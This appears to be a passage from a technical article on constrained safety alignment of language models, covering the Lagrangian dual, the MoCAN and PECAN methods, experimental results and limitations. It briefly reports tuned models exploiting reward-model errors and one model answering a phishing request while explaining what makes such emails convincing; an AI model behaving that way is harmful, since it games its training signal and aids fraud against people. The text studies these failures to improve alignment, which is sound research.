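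The KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, keeps the tuned model close to the reference. Without it, training tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, including Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) uses the exact solution of this problem to choose the dual variable before tuning the model.

### A reweighted reference model

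Papers on language models usually write $\lambda$ for the dual variable instead of $\nu$. For a single prompt, the Lagrangian is

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\big[r(y)+\lambda\,(g(y)-b)\big]-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference:

$$\pi_\lambda(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{Z_\lambda}\exp\Big(\frac{r(y)+\lambda g(y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

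where $Z_\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r+\lambda g$ and substituting into the Lagrangian gives

$$\beta\ln Z_\lambda-\lambda b-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best distribution is therefore $\pi_\lambda$. Averaging over prompts gives the dual function:

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\ln Z_\lambda(x)\big]-\lambda b.$$

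The slope of $D$ is the expected safety score under $\pi_\lambda$ minus $b$. Its curvature is the average variance of the safety score under $\pi_\lambda$, divided by $\beta$, so $D$ is convex. Minimising $D$ over $\lambda\ge0$ gives the optimal $\lambda$. Huang and colleagues bound the variance by $G$, the largest absolute safety score, but the correct bound is $G^2$. If the scores are 10 and $-10$ with equal probability, for example, $G$ is 10 and the variance is 100. With the correct bound, their convergence proof needs a smaller step size, but $D$ is still convex.

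The set of distributions is convex, because a mixture of distributions is also a distribution. As with the convex classes of models in constrained learning, there is therefore no duality gap as long as some distribution is safer than the limit requires. However, a language model with a fixed number of parameters may not be able to reproduce $\pi_\lambda$.

### One prompt with two answers

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often. The helpful one has $r=1$ and $g=0$, and the safe one has $r=0$ and $g=1$. Let $\beta=1$ and $b=0.6$, so the tuned model must give the safe answer at least 60% of the time.

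Without the constraint, the weights are $e$ for the helpful answer and 1 for the safe one, so the model gives the safe answer with probability $1/(1+e)$, or about 27%. With a multiplier of $\lambda$, the safe answer's weight becomes $e^\lambda$. Raising its probability to 60% requires $e^{\lambda-1}=0.6/0.4$, which gives $\lambda=1+\ln1.5\approx1.41$.

The dual function is

$$D(\lambda)=\ln\frac{e^{1-0.6\lambda}+e^{0.4\lambda}}2.$$

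The dual function falls from 0.62 at $\lambda=0$ to its minimum of 0.38 at $\lambda=1.41$. At that $\lambda$, the expected reward is 0.40 and the KL divergence is 0.02, so the original objective is also 0.38.

If the required safe share were only 20%, unconstrained tuning would already meet it, so $\lambda$ should be zero. Huang and colleagues point out that an earlier constrained method lets $\lambda$ go negative. In this example, that method would settle at $\lambda=-0.39$ and lower the safe share from 27% to exactly 20%.

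### Setting the price before training

Safe RLHF uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the method as updating the model's parameters jointly with the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which sets the weight of the safety constraint.

In the two-answer example, suppose each update raises $\lambda$ by the shortfall in the safe share. Starting from 0, the price goes to 0.33, 0.59, 0.79 and so on towards 1.41. If a new price requires more tuning, every step is expensive. But $D$ depends only on the reference model's answers and their scores, so Huang and colleagues can take all these steps before any tuning. Their main method, MoCAN, works as follows:

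1. Sample many answers to each prompt from the reference model, and score each one for helpfulness and safety.
2. Minimise $D$ over $\lambda\ge0$, using the stored scores. For each trial value of $\lambda$, reweight the answers by $\exp((r+\lambda g)/\beta)$ to estimate the slope.
3. Compare pairs of answers by their combined score $r+\lambda g$, and randomly label one as preferred, with the higher-scoring answer more likely to win.
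4. Tune the language model once on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without reinforcement learning.

The method sets the safety limit as a margin over the reference model's average score. In the two-answer example, the reference model averages 0.5, so $b=0.6$ is a margin of 0.1. Margins suit scores learned from comparisons, because adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the comparisons. It raises the tuned and reference averages equally, so the margin between them stays the same.

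A second method, PECAN, uses DPO to train one language model for helpfulness and another for safety, then uses their log-probabilities relative to the reference model as scores, in place of separate reward and safety models. With one safety constraint, this takes three rounds of tuning, so "one-shot" describes only the last step.

Huang and colleagues also object that alternating updates may never converge. In a standard example, one player changes $u$ to raise the product $uv$ while the other changes $v$ to lower it. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each step moves them about 0.5% further from the solution. The KL penalty removes this problem if the model is fully retuned for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, because the multiplier updates are then gradient descent on the convex function $D$ and converge with small enough steps. Safe RLHF only partially updates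 the model between changes to the multiplier, so it lacks this guarantee.

Other researchers have since worked on guarantees for alternating methods. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) bounds the total shortfall across all the models produced during training. With $K$ rounds and a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, the optimisation part of the average shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, and errors in the estimated scores add more terms. Developers release only one model, and a good average doesn't guarantee that the final one is good. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) therefore seeks guarantees for the last model.

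### Results on a 7-billion-parameter model

Huang and colleagues tuned Alpaca-7b-reproduced, a model that sometimes answers harmful requests. They used the reward and harm models released with Safe RLHF, reversing the sign of the harm score, and the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K dataset, which has about 27,000 pairs of answers for training and 3,000 for testing. To find $\lambda$, they sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They then tuned a separate model at each of eight prices, with $\beta=0.1$:

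| Price $\lambda$ | Predicted change in safety score | Measured change, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

At the lowest Lagrange multiplier, tuning made the model less safe than the reference model. Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, one of them at its edge, and the other two were too low. At the three highest multipliers, the interval's midpoint is 0.1 to 0.2 points below the prediction. Setting the multiplier in advance leaves no chance to correct such a shortfall, whereas an alternating method can measure it and raise the multiplier.

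The same safety model defined the constraint and measured the result, so these figures test the optimisation more than the safety of the answers. As a separate check, GPT-4-turbo compared each tuned model's answers with the reference model's. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN had the best safety win rate of the methods tested, including Safe RLHF. PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, probably because its log-probabilities predict human preferences less reliably than the reward and safety models do. But the safety win rate partly reflects helpfulness, because the instructions for the safety comparison open with a request to evaluate "helpfulness and quality" and include a criterion that answers that are already safe should be more helpful.

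The estimate of $\lambda$ stabilised at about 600 prompts. With fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, the estimate was too high, especially for strict margins. With only one answer per prompt, there are no other answers to shift weight to, so the estimated safety score never improves and $\lambda$ rises without limit.

Tuning one model took about 15 hours on a single A6000 graphics processor. Huang and colleagues claim this is at least 25% less time than earlier methods need, based on another team's report of 20 hours on a faster processor. They estimate 40 to 60 hours for Safe RLHF, whose running time is unpublished. Nobody ran the methods on the same hardware and data, so the amount of time saved is uncertain.

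### When the safety model is wrong

Training can only enforce the constraint on the estimated safety score $\hat g$, which may differ from the true score $g$. Huang and colleagues measure the error by taking two random answers from the reference model and comparing the true difference in their safety scores with the estimated one. Let $\varepsilon_g$ be the root-mean-square error in that difference. The main text says that the true safety margin falls short of $b$ by at most a multiple of $\varepsilon_g$. The appendix gives the multiple, which can be large:

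$$\text{shortfall}\le\frac{1+W}{\sqrt2}\,\varepsilon_g,\qquad W=\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2\big]}.$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the tuned model. If it stays close to the reference, $W$ is near 1. In the two-answer example $W=1.02$, and the shortfall is at most about $1.4\,\varepsilon_g$.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer once in 10,000 tries, and the safety model scores that answer 10 points too high but scores every other answer correctly. The answer is so rare that $\varepsilon_g$ is only 0.14. If tuning raises the answer's probability to 60%, $W$ is 60 and the bound allows a shortfall of 6.1 points, close to the actual shortfall of 6.0. At $\beta=0.1$, a lead of only 0.96 in the combined score causes that increase in probability. A safety model with a small average error on the reference model's answers can therefore still cause a large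 shortfall after tuning.

### Safe on average

Even with a perfect safety model, the constraint applies only to the average over prompts and answers. For example, two equally common prompts might each have a safe answer ($g=1$) and an unsafe one ($g=0$) that the reference model gives equally often. On the first prompt both answers are equally helpful, while on the second the unsafe answer has a reward 3 points higher. With $\beta=1$ and a required average of 0.6, the constraint's Lagrange multiplier is about 2.17. The tuned model then gives the safe answer 90% of the time on the first prompt but only 30% on the second. The average is 60%, so the model meets the constraint, but an attacker who uses the second prompt would get the unsafe answer 70% of the time.

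Huang and colleagues give a similar example. Asked how to write a phishing email, the MoCAN model with $\lambda=2$, their largest multiplier, replies that this is illegal and then explains what makes such emails convincing. Jailbreaks are a further problem because they may look nothing like the training prompts, and the constraint does not cover prompts outside the training distribution.

Several later methods change what the constraint covers:

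- *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety for each prompt and answer separately, so a very safe answer elsewhere cannot make an unsafe one count as safe.
- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), by Chittepu and colleagues, addresses the lack of any formal guarantee on how likely Safe RLHF's trained model is to meet its constraint.
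- *Every Sample Counts* (2026) puts a constraint on each training sample. Prompts outside the training set still have no constraint of their own.
- *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses chance constraints, which limit how often a requirement fails, much as probabilistic robustness does for perturbations.

*Beyond Average Safety* also tests a primal-dual version of its method, which takes less computation because it adjusts a dual variable instead of computing a separate gradient for the constraint. On three tasks, the two versions' utility scores were within 0.02 of each other. The primal-dual version caused more harm than the main method on news classification and school mathematics, and about the same on film reviews.

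*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the language model frozen and uses a Lagrange multiplier to weigh reward against harm while the model generates its answer.

### How much comes from constrained learning theory

Hassani co-wrote both the 2021 robustness paper and the 2024 paper on language models by Huang and colleagues, but the later paper does not cite the earlier one. To support the absence of a duality gap, Huang and colleagues cite a paper on safe reinforcement learning by Paternain, Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Ribeiro. They do not cite Chamon and Ribeiro's general theory of constrained learning. The language-model problem is also convex over distributions, so standard duality theory would be enough to show that there is no gap.

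The problem itself has no perturbation set and no inner maximum, and MoCAN fixes its dual variable before training, whereas DALE adjusts it throughout.

The work on safety tuning and the earlier work on robustness share more mathematics than the citations suggest. Huang and colleagues note that their approach also works with other measures of distance from the reference model. With the chi-squared divergence, the best distribution has the same cut-off form as the 2021 density over perturbations, with the reference model replacing uniform noise and the combined score replacing the loss.

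Work from Ribeiro's side in 2025 connects more closely to the earlier theory because it covers models that are real networks and can't represent every distribution. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* describes its method as alternating between maximising the Lagrangian over the language model's parameters and updating the dual variable. It compares the best value over all distributions with the dual value over the network's parameters. It also bounds how far the resulting models are from optimal, in both the objective and the constraints, when the dual variable is nearly right. It concludes that dual methods can find the best constrained model up to an error that depends on how well the network can represent the distributions it needs. The 2021 guarantee has a similar term, $\alpha$, for how closely a network can match an average of two models. The experiments again use PKU-SafeRLHF data.

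*Every Sample Counts* has the most direct documented link to the Penn work. It cites Chamon and Ribeiro's theory, a later paper by Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro on near-optimal solutions of constrained learning problems, and AL-CoLe, the augmented Lagrangian method.
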